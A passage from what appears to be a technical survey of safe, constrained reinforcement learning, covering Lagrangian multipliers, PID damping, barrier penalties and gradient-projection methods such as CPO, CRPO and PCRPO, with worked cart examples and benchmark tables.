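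Data from real machines can be even more one-sided. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) points out that a person steering a robot remotely to collect data may stop before a collision, so the data contain only safe runs. Ending each run at the first violation also narrows the data. Sun and colleagues placed a randomly moving agent in a maze with lava, and the agent saw much less of the maze when touching the lava ended the run.

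Some of the resulting errors are hard to spot. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), high-reward states looked safer than others because the agent had visited them more often and its estimates for them were less uncertain. An overly tight constraint can also prevent the agent from learning the task. In *SAFER* (2022), tightening the bound far enough lowered both violations and task success because the agent explored too little.

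The designer can detect this kind of shortage by logging the share of stored transitions that are unsafe or close to the edge of the safe region, along with the safety critic's error in those states. In a simulator, this error is easy to measure by starting runs near the edge and comparing predicted harm with actual harm. If the error grows as violations become rarer, the agent has too little data about dangerous states.

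*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proposes a rule for when an agent should stop exploring to find more safe states. The agent makes an optimistic plan, which assumes that every state that might be safe is safe and that unexplored states are as rewarding as they could plausibly be. If even this plan stays among the states already known to be safe, the agent stops looking for more, because finding them would not raise its return.

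The value of knowing how hard the cart can brake depends on where it starts. Suppose it has never braked harder than 0.3 and its controller plans for no more than that. From rest in the middle, the cart has to start braking at $p = 0.23$ instead of 0.5, and it reaches $p = 1$ about 0.9 units of time later. With steps of 0.1, this lowers the return by about 2, which hardly justifies a risky braking test near the edge. But if the cart starts at $p = 0.5$ with speed 0.8, braking at 0.3 would take it to 1.57, and only harder braking can keep it inside.

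### Plotting return against violations

To measure how much return a constraint sacrifices, the designer needs several policies, with the constraint ranging from absent to very strict, all tested with the same starting states and run lengths. Plotting each policy's violation rate on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis puts the best policies in the upper left. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) plots a small point for every trained policy and a large one for the average of five training runs with different random seeds, which makes it easy to see whether two methods differ by more than luck. Yang and colleagues use a logarithmic axis for safety cost, which spreads out the low values but cannot show zero.

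Zhang and colleagues provide the numbers for such a plot. Their simulated humanoid had to walk without entering protected areas representing the space people occupy. They tested their own learned filter and a simple safety filter at four settings.

| Controller | Runs with a violation | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 19.63% | 2,428 |
| Simple filter, loosest setting | 5.20% | 2,373 |
| Simple filter, second loosest | 0.29% | 2,362 |
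| Simple filter, second strictest | 0.05% | 2,182 |
| Simple filter, strictest | 0.05% | 2,094 |
| Learned filter | 0.05% | 2,365 |

With the simple filter, reducing the violation rate from 19.63% to 0.29% lowered the return by only 66, or less than 3%. Reducing it further to 0.05% lowered the return by another 180. The learned filter has the same low violation rate and a return of 2,365, so nearly all of that extra loss came from the simple filter, which relies on a simplified model of the robot. Testing only the simple filter would therefore have overstated how much return must be given up to remove the last few violations. The lowest rates are based on very few runs with violations, since 0.05% of the 4,096 test runs is two runs and 0.29% is twelve.

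The best achievable curve of return against violation rate never falls below a straight line between two of its points, because an operator could pick one of the two policies at random before each run and get the average of their returns and violation rates. A policy clearly below the line is therefore worse than it needs to be. This check requires linear axes, because a logarithmic axis bends the line. The mixture is only a basis for comparison, and nobody would want to deploy it if one of the two policies is dangerous.

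### Telling an unavoidable loss from one caused by the method

The unavoidable part of a performance loss is the part that the best safe policy also suffers. On a small problem with known dynamics, the designer can compute that policy. Zhang and colleagues did so for the cart, measuring return on a different scale from the discounted one above. The best safe controller scored −219.37, their learned method −220.64, and a policy trained with the simple filter −241.39. The learned method therefore fell 1.27 short of the best safe controller, and the policy trained with the simple filter fell 22.02 short. A looser version of the simple filter scored −187.46, better than any safe policy can, but it violated the limit in every run.

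For most robots, nobody can compute the best safe policy, but any policy that meets the safety requirement gives an upper bound on the unavoidable loss in return. The humanoid's learned filter reduced the return by 63 from the unfiltered 2,428, so achieving a violation rate of 0.05% need not reduce the return by more than 2.6%. This assumes that the unfiltered policy was close to the best one for reward alone.

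Comparing methods that are about equally safe can also show whether worse performance was necessary for that safety. Li and colleagues tested their own method, COX-Q, and a version of an earlier method, ORAC, on a simulated overtaking task. In 2,000 test runs, COX-Q had 99 collisions and ORAC had 97. ORAC ran out of time in 887 runs and COX-Q in none, so ORAC's hesitation made it almost no safer. However, the researchers trained each method only once, and another training run might have given a smaller gap in timeouts.

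When the requirement is a budget for expected cost, a policy that leaves some of the budget unused may have given up return. Fan and colleagues prove that if every best-rewarded policy exceeds the budget, the best policy within the budget uses all of it. If it did not, switching to a best-rewarded policy in a small share of the runs, as the cart did in one run out of 40, would raise the average return without exceeding the budget. So if every best-rewarded policy exceeds a budget of 25, a policy with a mean cost of 10 has given up some return. A policy can also use the whole budget and still do the task badly. The test does not apply when the requirement is avoidance with probability one, because there is no budget.

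The designer can also loosen the constraint and check how reward and safety change. In *SB-TRPO*, loosening the cost limit to 15 made the standard algorithms much less safe on the easier tasks and hardly raised their rewards. The stricter limit had evidently reduced those rewards very little, so any shortfall in return on those tasks had another cause. On harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

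### Whether violations are tolerable during training

Curves for finished policies don't show what happened during training. In the overtaking task, ORAC and COX-Q were almost equally safe in tests, but ORAC had 3,215 collisions and off-road events during training, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. If the training took place on a real road, that difference would matter more than the test results.

Before choosing a method, the designer therefore has to decide whether training may include violations. Violations are usually acceptable in a simulator, which makes the shortage of data about danger much easier to fix. The designer can start runs at the edge of the feasible set or, as Yang and colleagues do only in simulators, train a second policy to cause violations on purpose. The constraint still reduces task performance, and updates for performance and safety may still conflict, but the designer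 can choose the method that gives the best finished policy.

On a real machine, violations may be unacceptable from the first run, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses. The agent then depends on prior knowledge, such as the initial model that Vignola and colleagues assume. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) limit the agent's expected cost. They show that if the designer can supply a policy that stays below this limit by some margin, the agent can, with high probability, learn without ever exceeding it. If such a policy exists but is unknown, they guarantee only that the total excess stays bounded.

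For the cart, standing still in the middle is such a policy. A car in fast traffic has no equally obvious one, so the designer has to find one before the first real run. A project that trains in simulation and then continues on the robot needs a separate decision for each phase.

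## Weighing safety against reward with penalties and multipliers

Most safe learning methods combine reward and cost into one number and train the policy on it. The hard part is deciding how much reward one unit of cost is worth.

### A fixed penalty

In the simplest version, the designer picks a weight $w$ and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize

$$J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi),$$

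where $J_r$ is the policy's expected return and $J_c$ its expected cost.

Suppose the cart only has to choose where to rest, anywhere from the limit at $p = 1$ to the target at $p = 2$. Its reward per step is $-(2-p)$. Let the cost be the harm itself, $p - 1$. The penalized reward is then

$$-(2-p) - w(p-1) = (1-w)\,p + w - 2 .$$

This is linear in $p$, so the best resting position is the target for any weight below 1 and the limit for any weight above 1. If the requirement allows a mean excess of 0.3, the best position is 1.3, with a reward of −0.7, but no weight makes 1.3 score higher than both the target and the limit.

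The response is all-or-nothing because the reward and penalty are both linear. If the reward were $-(2-p)^2$ instead, the best position would be $2 - w/2$, and a weight of 1.4 would put the cart at 1.3. The designer would still have to find that weight. With a weight of 1.2, the cart would exceed the allowance by 0.1, and multiplying all rewards by ten would change the right weight to 14.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues that choosing such weights can be as hard as solving the constrained problem, because a weight has no simple relation to the cost of the resulting policy. Weights also transfer badly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest weight that kept the return above 75% of its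 unpenalized level was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

A designer can also penalize only the part of the mean cost that exceeds the budget. On the cart, subtracting $\rho \max(0,\, p - 1.3)$ from the reward makes 1.3 the best position for every $\rho$ above 1. With a squared penalty, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\max(0,\, p-1.3)^2$, the best position is instead $1.3 + 1/\rho$, which is over the budget for any finite $\rho$.

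Making $\rho$ very large does not make the straight penalty a complete solution. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that large factors amplify errors in the estimated gradients. Large factors also make the updates lopsided. With $\rho = 10$ and a step size of 0.1, the cart's resting position moves up by 0.1 per update while it is below 1.3, and down by 0.9 once it is above, which sends it back to the limit.

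### Adjusting the weight during training

The *Lagrangian* method, which takes its name from a classical technique for constrained optimization, leaves the choice of weight to the training algorithm. It replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier $\lambda$ and looks for a solution of

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; L(\pi, \lambda), \qquad L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

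where $d$ is the cost budget. A solution is a *saddle point*: no other policy gives a higher $L$ at that multiplier, and no other multiplier gives a lower $L$ for that policy. A policy that exceeds the budget cannot be part of one, because raising $\lambda$ would always lower $L$ further.

Training alternates between two steps. The policy step follows the combined gradient, and the multiplier step compares the measured cost with the budget:

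$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\,(g_r - \lambda\, g_c), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

Here $g_r$ and $g_c$ are again the gradients of return and cost, and $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ are step sizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises while the policy exceeds its cost budget and can fall once the policy is comfortably within that budget. Adding a learned multiplier to an existing algorithm takes few changes. The most common combination, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small.

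Both steps normally use runs that begin from the same starting states, which is awkward on a machine that can't be reset. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, prove that estimates taken from the machine's current state can still point in an improving direction, provided the policy visits similar states from there as from the original start. The similarity must be closer as the policy nears the optimum. The proof does not guarantee that the training runs are safe. In a simulation, the researchers encouraged safe runs by approaching the best policy from within the safety requirement.

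The cart example illustrates the two steps. Suppose the allowed mean excess is 0.3, the multiplier's step size is 0.1, and training finds the best resting position after every multiplier update. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the cart rests at 2, where its excess is 1, so the multiplier rises by 0.07 per update. After 15 updates the multiplier is above 1 and the cart moves to the limit. The excess there is 0, so the multiplier falls by 0.03 per update until it drops below 1 and the cart returns to 2.

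This continues forever. Since each rise is larger than each fall, the cart spends about 30% of the updates at 2 and 70% at 1. Averaged over many updates, its excess is 0.3 and its reward is −0.7, which match the best constrained policy. But whenever training stops, the final policy leaves the cart either at 1, with 0.3 less reward than the best constrained policy, or at 2, with more than three times the allowed excess.

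### What duality guarantees

For each multiplier, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy can reach. On the cart,

$$D(\lambda) = \begin{cases} -0.7\,\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 1,\\ 0.3\,\lambda - 1 & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

Its minimum, at $\lambda = 1$, is −0.7, the reward of the best position within the allowance. Minimizing over the multiplier therefore finds the right value.

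Paternain and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, provided some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Optimization researchers call the agreement *strong duality*, or a zero duality gap, and the margin requirement *Slater's condition*. The result is not obvious, because return and cost are not concave or convex functions of the policy, and problems without that structure often have a gap.

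The proof represents each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are linear in these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so its return and cost are the same weighted average of their returns and costs.

The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, so a straight line touches its graph from above at the chosen budget. The slope of that line is the right multiplier, and it measures how fast the best return rises as the budget increases. Raising the cart's budget from 0.3 to 0.4 raises its best return from −0.7 to −0.6, so the slope is 1.

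Slater's condition fails when the budget is zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Strong duality may still hold, as it does for the cart, but the multiplier step can raise the multiplier after a violation and never lower it, so a few accidents early in training leave the penalty permanently higher. A small positive budget avoids this but permits a little cost.

Strong duality also assumes that training can choose among all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can match any policy to within an error $\epsilon$ in the action probabilities, Paternain and colleagues show that the optimal value changes by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. They add that most networks in use cannot match every policy this closely, because they output only the mean of the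 action and sometimes its variance. Paternain and colleagues also assume that training nearly maximizes $L$ at every multiplier, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the policy step exactly, the gap vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step per multiplier update, and the agent failed to learn the task when the policy was very coarse.

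### Why the right multiplier may not give a safe policy

When the duality gap is zero, the right multiplier gives the best achievable value, but a policy that maximizes $L$ at that multiplier can still violate the constraint. On the cart, for example, $L$ at $\lambda = 1$ is −0.7 for every resting position, including 2.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. The optimal multipliers are both 1, but at those values every policy scores the same, so the multipliers don't determine how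 the agent should behave. If both are slightly lower, the agent spends half its time at the base and may neglect a site. If one site's multiplier is higher than both 1 and the other multiplier, the agent stays at that site forever.

Such ties are to be expected. A problem without constraints always has a best policy that does not randomize, but a constrained problem often has none. For instance, if the cart could rest only at 1 or at 2, it would do best to rest at 2 in 30% of its runs. Whenever the best constrained policy has to randomize, the penalized problem at the right multiplier also has a best policy that does not, and the training algorithm may find that one instead.

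One option is to store the policies from many updates and pick one at random before each run. This reproduces their average behavior, but it requires storing many networks. Averaging the networks' weights does not give the same result, because a policy's behavior is not linear in its weights.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier after training. They add it to the state and train a single policy that works for every value of the multiplier. During operation, the multiplier tracks how far the policy has fallen short of each requirement, and the policy changes its behavior when a shortfall grows. They prove that, over a long enough run, the time averages meet the constraints with probability one and the reward is close to optimal. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

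The guarantee covers only averages, so it is poorly suited to preventing collisions. A cart controlled this way would spend about 30% of its time at 2, one unit past the limit, and the average would still satisfy the constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record of the constraint to the state. Its penalty is bounded, which makes it possible to prove limits on the total lost reward and total violation. It contrasts this with an earlier method that imposes an infinite penalty when the budget runs out, aiming to satisfy the constraint in every run.

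### Damping the multiplier

In practice, training changes the policy in small steps and does not find the best policy between multiplier updates, so the policy lags behind the multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also trained a policy this way in the three-location example. One multiplier crossed 1 at about update 382,000, but the policy's behavior changed only at about update 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the next swing larger.

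The same happens if the cart's resting position $p$ moves by $0.1\,(1-\lambda)$ per update while the multiplier $\lambda$ moves by $0.1\,(p - 1.3)$. The position swings around 1.3 in cycles of about 63 updates and never settles. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the position does, when the cart is already back at 1.3 and moving inward.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same quarter-cycle delay in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot. Badly tuned *integral* controllers, which respond only to accumulated error, produce the same pattern. The ordinary multiplier step is an integral controller because it adds up past violations. Stooke and colleagues extend an earlier analysis by Platt and Barr, which shows that any damping has to come from the curvature of the reward and cost.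 The cart's reward and cost are both straight lines, so they provide no damping.

Their remedy was to borrow the other two terms of the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in industry. After measuring the cost $J_c$, the algorithm sets

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\, I + K_D\, \max(0,\; J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\big),$$

where $I$ is the running sum of $J_c - d$, kept at zero or above, and $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous cost. The proportional term responds at once to the present violation. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the policy reaches the budget, and ignores a falling one. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method. For the cart, a proportional gain of 1 shrinks the swing to less than 5% of its size within one cycle.

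In most of Stooke and colleagues' simulated tasks, the ordinary method overshot the budget or oscillated around it, and proportional control damped most of this. A faster integral term also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the return. With proportional control, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the policy could keep improving at the task.

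They also rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, because gains that suit one version of a task fail on another whose rewards are ten times larger. Training then went almost identically for reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

The damping depends on good gains, and the PID method has had mixed results in later tests. Belouadah and colleagues ran it on a task in which a simulated robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. It earned a return of 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary multiplier, at a similar cost. On a running task, it did far better than the ordinary multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates the combined effect of all disturbances on the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its formula.

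### Correcting violations faster

Belouadah and colleagues propose constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), which keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a correction while the policy is over budget. If the policy exceeds the budget by $g$ and the cost gradient has length $\lVert g_c\rVert$, the shortest parameter change that removes the violation has a length of about $g/\lVert g_c\rVert$. For an excess of 10, this length is 2 if the gradient has length 5 and 0.2 if it has length 50. A method that ignores this difference will overshoot where cost changes steeply and recover slowly where it changes gradually.

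CSPO therefore uses the effective multiplier

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation the correction aims to remove. The correction vanishes within the budget, so it does not change which policies solve the constrained problem. On the cart, where the gradient has length 1, it amounts to a proportional term that works only above 1.3.

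Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25 and five random seeds. The table gives results for three of the tasks. Recovery time is the average number of training rounds, each 20,000 steps long, that the mean cost takes to return to the budget after exceeding it.

| Task | Method | Return | Cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | Ordinary multiplier | 21.8 | 22.0 | 7.1 |
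| | PID | 6.4 | 25.1 | 6.5 |
| | CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 | 3.1 |
| Four-legged walking | Ordinary multiplier | 3,134 | 24.3 | 14.0 |
| | PID | 3,190 | 25.3 | 8.9 |
| | CSPO | 3,232 | 24.5 | 5.2 |
| Two-legged running | Ordinary multiplier | 1,841 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| | PID | 2,798 | 24.2 | 9.3 |
| | CSPO | 2,008 | 15.5 | 8.2 |

CSPO recovered faster than the ordinary multiplier and PID in all nine tasks, but it did not always violate the budget less often. It had as many violations as the ordinary multiplier in the walking task and more in one navigation task. In the running task, it left much of the budget unused and earned a much lower return than PID. The older method FOCOPS did better still, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

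The researchers used $\alpha = 0.3$ for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. A version that sets $\alpha$ automatically was about as safe but did not consistently get more reward. Even in the fastest recovery in the table, 3.1 rounds, the policy was over budget for about 60 runs of 1,000 steps.

### Penalties that begin before the budget runs out

All the corrections so far, apart from the derivative term, wait for a violation. *Proactive constrained policy optimization* raises the penalty as the policy approaches the budget. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier. With $g = J_c - d$, which is negative within the budget, the penalty is

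$$\phi(g) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) \quad \text{for } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2},$$

and beyond that point it continues as a straight line with slope $\tau$. The straight part keeps the penalty finite when the policy does exceed the budget, where a pure logarithm would be undefined.

A barrier always leaves some of the budget unused. On the cart, the best position under this penalty is $1.3 - 1/\tau$, or 1.2 for $\tau = 10$, where the reward is 0.1 below the best possible. This loss equals the upper bound $1/\tau$ that Yang and colleagues prove for a single constraint when the barrier is the only addition to the reward. A larger $\tau$ reduces the loss but makes the penalty steeper at the edge, which brings back the problem of large fixed penalties.

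The full method also rewards exploration near the budget, in proportion to how strongly an action affects future cost. The formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount, and the barrier has to outweigh that bonus.

In each of four simulated locomotion tasks, with six seeds per task, the method kept its mean cost at 94% to 97% of the budget, as one would expect from a barrier. Its main advantage was consistency. In the running task, with a budget of 450, it had a return of 3,747 ± 167 and a cost of 432 ± 16, while a Lagrangian method had a return of 3,303 ± 1,634 and a cost of 515 ± 294. The budgets, between 250 and 465, were half the cost of an unconstrained agent, so the tests provide little evidence about budgets as strict as 25. Yang and colleagues abbreviate their method as PCPO, which is also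 the usual name of an unrelated projection method from 2020.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty that becomes a small bonus when the agent is within the budget. The bonus levels off, so the agent gains little by being extremely cautious. They state that the method solves the original constrained problem whenever the penalty factor is at least as large as the right multiplier, but this is false for the cart. With a factor of 2 and a bonus that levels off at 0.2, their formula makes 1.23 the best position instead of 1.3. Only a factor of exactly 1 gives the right answer, so the designer again has to know the multiplier in advance. The error is small if the bonus is small, and being slightly under budget may be welcome.

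Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead change how the multiplier responds to cost. They observe that for a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimizes $L$ jumps from 0 to its largest permitted value as the cost crosses the budget. Their method replaces this jump with a smooth rise. It adds the mean cost to a second average that gives more weight to runs with a high penalized return, then subtracts the budget. If the result is positive, the multiplier rises with it, at a rate that depends on a constant $\beta$.

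Because the method adds two averages, the penalty can begin while the cost is still well within the budget. If both averages are 15 and the budget is 25, their sum of 30 already makes the multiplier positive. On the cart, where every run has the same cost, the multiplier is $\beta\,(2(p-1) - 0.3)$, and a policy that changes in small steps settles where this equals 1. It settles at $p = 1.3$ for $\beta = 10/3$, at $p = 1.2$ for $\beta = 10$, and at $p = 1.4$, which is over the allowance, for $\beta = 2$. Yu and colleagues give a formula for the right $\beta$, but using it requires knowing the right multiplier. Smoothing can therefore stop the swings and still let training settle away from the budget.

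The paper reports that its method both met the mean-cost budget and beat the human baseline's mean reward in 6 of 18 settings of HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees first-person images. In four of those six, its cost was also lower than the human baseline's.

A single multiplier weighs cost equally in every state, although the right penalty near a hazard may be far too high elsewhere. Some methods therefore train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this tends to make oscillations worse, partly because the network generalizes from dangerous states to safe ones nearby and penalizes them too. To reduce the oscillations, the paper adds a quadratic penalty that takes effect immediately, before the multipliers have adjusted.

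### The same multiplier in language models

Developers of language models use the same method to balance helpfulness against harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge the helpfulness and the harmfulness of answers separately. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments, and a multiplier weighs the two while they fine-tune the language model. The constraint applies to the average over prompts, and the cost of a harmless answer can be negative, so three answers with a cost of −2 can offset one with a cost of 6. Rectified policy optimization, which Peng, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, counts only the positive part of each prompt's cost, so safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. As long as the model only writes text, its dynamics are fully known, because the next state is the text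 so far plus the word just added. The cost is uncertain because the cost model only approximates human judgment. Once the model also runs programs or talks with a user, the next state depends on how they respond, so the dynamics are unknown.

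## Choosing policy updates that serve both aims

A multiplier lags behind the policy because it builds up from past violations. Other methods choose each policy update from the current cost and gradients, and most need no multiplier.

A policy with two parameters is enough to compare these methods. Suppose the gradient of the return is $g_r = (4, 0)$ and the direction that lowers expected cost fastest is $g_s = -g_c = (-1, 1)$. A small parameter change $v$ then raises the return by about $g_r \cdot v$ and lowers the cost by about $g_s \cdot v$. The two directions are 135 degrees apart, so they conflict. Their sum, $(3, 1)$, raises the return but also raises the cost, because $g_s \cdot (3, 1) = -2$.

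### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO. At every update, CPO considers policies that behave almost like the current one and stay within the cost budget $d$, and looks for the one with the highest return.

Running every candidate policy would take too long, so CPO predicts each one's return and cost from the current policy's runs. The prediction accounts for the new policy's different actions but assumes it visits the same states as the old one. If the cart learns to accelerate harder, for example, it will arrive near the edge at speeds the old runs never included. The prediction is therefore accurate only for small policy changes. CPO keeps them small with a *trust region*, a limit on the average KL divergence, which measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones.

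For a neural network, CPO replaces the return and the cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The update $v$ then solves

$$\max_{v}\; g_r \cdot v \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c + g_c \cdot v \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\, v^{\top} H v \le \delta,$$

where $J_c$ is the current expected cost, $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region, and the matrix $H$ translates parameter changes into KL divergence.

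Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$v = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^{\top} H^{-1} g_c}}\; H^{-1} g_c .$$

In the two-parameter example, let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so a step's length can be at most 1. The table gives CPO's step for policies at different distances from the budget.

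| Cost minus budget | Step | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or lower | (1, 0) | +4.00 | +1.00 |
| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | +2.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.41, 0.91) | +1.65 | −0.50 |
| 1.2 | (−0.23, 0.97) | −0.90 | −1.20 |
| above 1.41 (recovery) | (−0.71, 0.71) | −2.83 | −1.41 |

Well inside the budget, CPO follows the reward gradient. At the budget, it raises the return without changing the cost. Once the excess is above 1, the step lowers the return. At an excess of 1.2, an ordinary CPO step is more than 90 degrees from the reward gradient, so the angle alone does not prove that the policy was in recovery. *SB-TRPO* found most CPO updates at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient and takes this as a sign that CPO spends much of its time in recovery.

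Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in future cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. The researchers also derived an update that keeps the cost within the budget if it starts there, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

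Because the approximations cause further errors, CPO tests each proposed step with a backtracking line search, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, before accepting it. Belouadah and colleagues explain that CPO also avoids inverting $H$, which would take a lot of computation for a large network, by using an iterative method called conjugate gradients. Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, point out that CPO often broke its constraints in later benchmarks, contrary to the original results, and partly blame the small number of conjugate gradient iterations.

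CPO is still a standard baseline and a starting point for new methods, including Tangri and Calliess's Cantelli method. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, describes a 2020 variant called projection-based constrained policy optimization, which first takes the best step for reward and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearized constraint. At the budget in the example, it would step to $(1, 0)$ and then back to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The resulting step is in the same direction as CPO's but about 30% shorter.

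### Switching between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) proposed a much simpler rule in *CRPO*. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the policy's cost. If the cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy only to raise the return. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to lower the cost. When there are several constraints, it picks any one that the policy violates and lowers that constraint's cost. After training, it chooses a policy at random from those that passed the cost check.

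Suppose the cart's budget again allows a resting position of up to 1.3, the tolerance is 0.05, and each update moves the position by 0.1. Starting at the limit, $p = 1$, the cart moves out to 1.4, where it fails the check, and then alternates between 1.3 and 1.4. The random choice at the end excludes 1.4, so after a long run it almost always gives 1.3. CRPO corrects an excess at the next update, whereas the ordinary multiplier made the cart swing in cycles of about 63 updates.

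Xu and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates of CRPO, both the shortfall in return and the excess cost are at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. For an earlier multiplier method, the known bound on excess cost shrank only as $1/T^{1/4}$ when the policy used function approximation. Halving the bound on excess cost therefore takes four times as many updates with CRPO, compared with 16 times as many with the multiplier method. CRPO also doesn't need a safe starting policy.

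CRPO repeatedly exceeds the budget during training because each reward step ignores cost. In the two-parameter example, a reward step adds 4 to the cost per unit of step size, and a cost step subtracts 2. CRPO therefore needs two cost steps to offset the cost increase from one reward step. The three steps sum to $(4,0) + 2(-1,1) = (2, 2)$, which is the direction CPO takes at the budget, but CRPO follows a zigzag path.

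In *CAPO*, Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) tried to prevent the zigzag by predicting whether a reward step would raise the cost. If so, they multiplied the step by a factor that leaves the predicted cost unchanged. This works when the cost falls and then rises along the step, because a shorter step avoids the rise. But if the cost rises from the start and curves upward, the factor is negative and the policy moves against the reward gradient. On one navigation task, the method exceeded the budget less often than CPO but also earned less reward.

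### Removing the opposing parts

A fixed weighted average of the two directions improves both aims only for certain weights. In the example, the weight on the reward direction must lie between 0.20 and 0.33, and this range shifts as training changes the gradients.

The projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO) of Gu and colleagues avoids the search for a weight. When the directions conflict, it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

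$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\, g_s, \qquad g_s^+ = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r .$$

The inner product $g_r \cdot g_s$ is −4, so

$$g_r^+ = (4,0) + 2\,(-1,1) = (2,2), \qquad g_s^+ = (-1,1) + \tfrac14\,(4,0) = (0,1).$$

The first of these raises the return without changing the cost, and the second lowers the cost without changing the return. PCRPO averages them, which gives $(1, 1.5)$. To first order, this direction raises the return by 4 and lowers the cost by 0.5 per unit of step size. When the original directions do not conflict, PCRPO averages them directly.

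Both projections are necessary. A variant inspired by gradient surgery, an older technique from multi-task learning, projects only the safety direction. It would average $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(2, 0.5)$, which raises the cost by 1.5. Gu and colleagues tested this variant on a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, and it did worse than PCRPO on both reward and cost.

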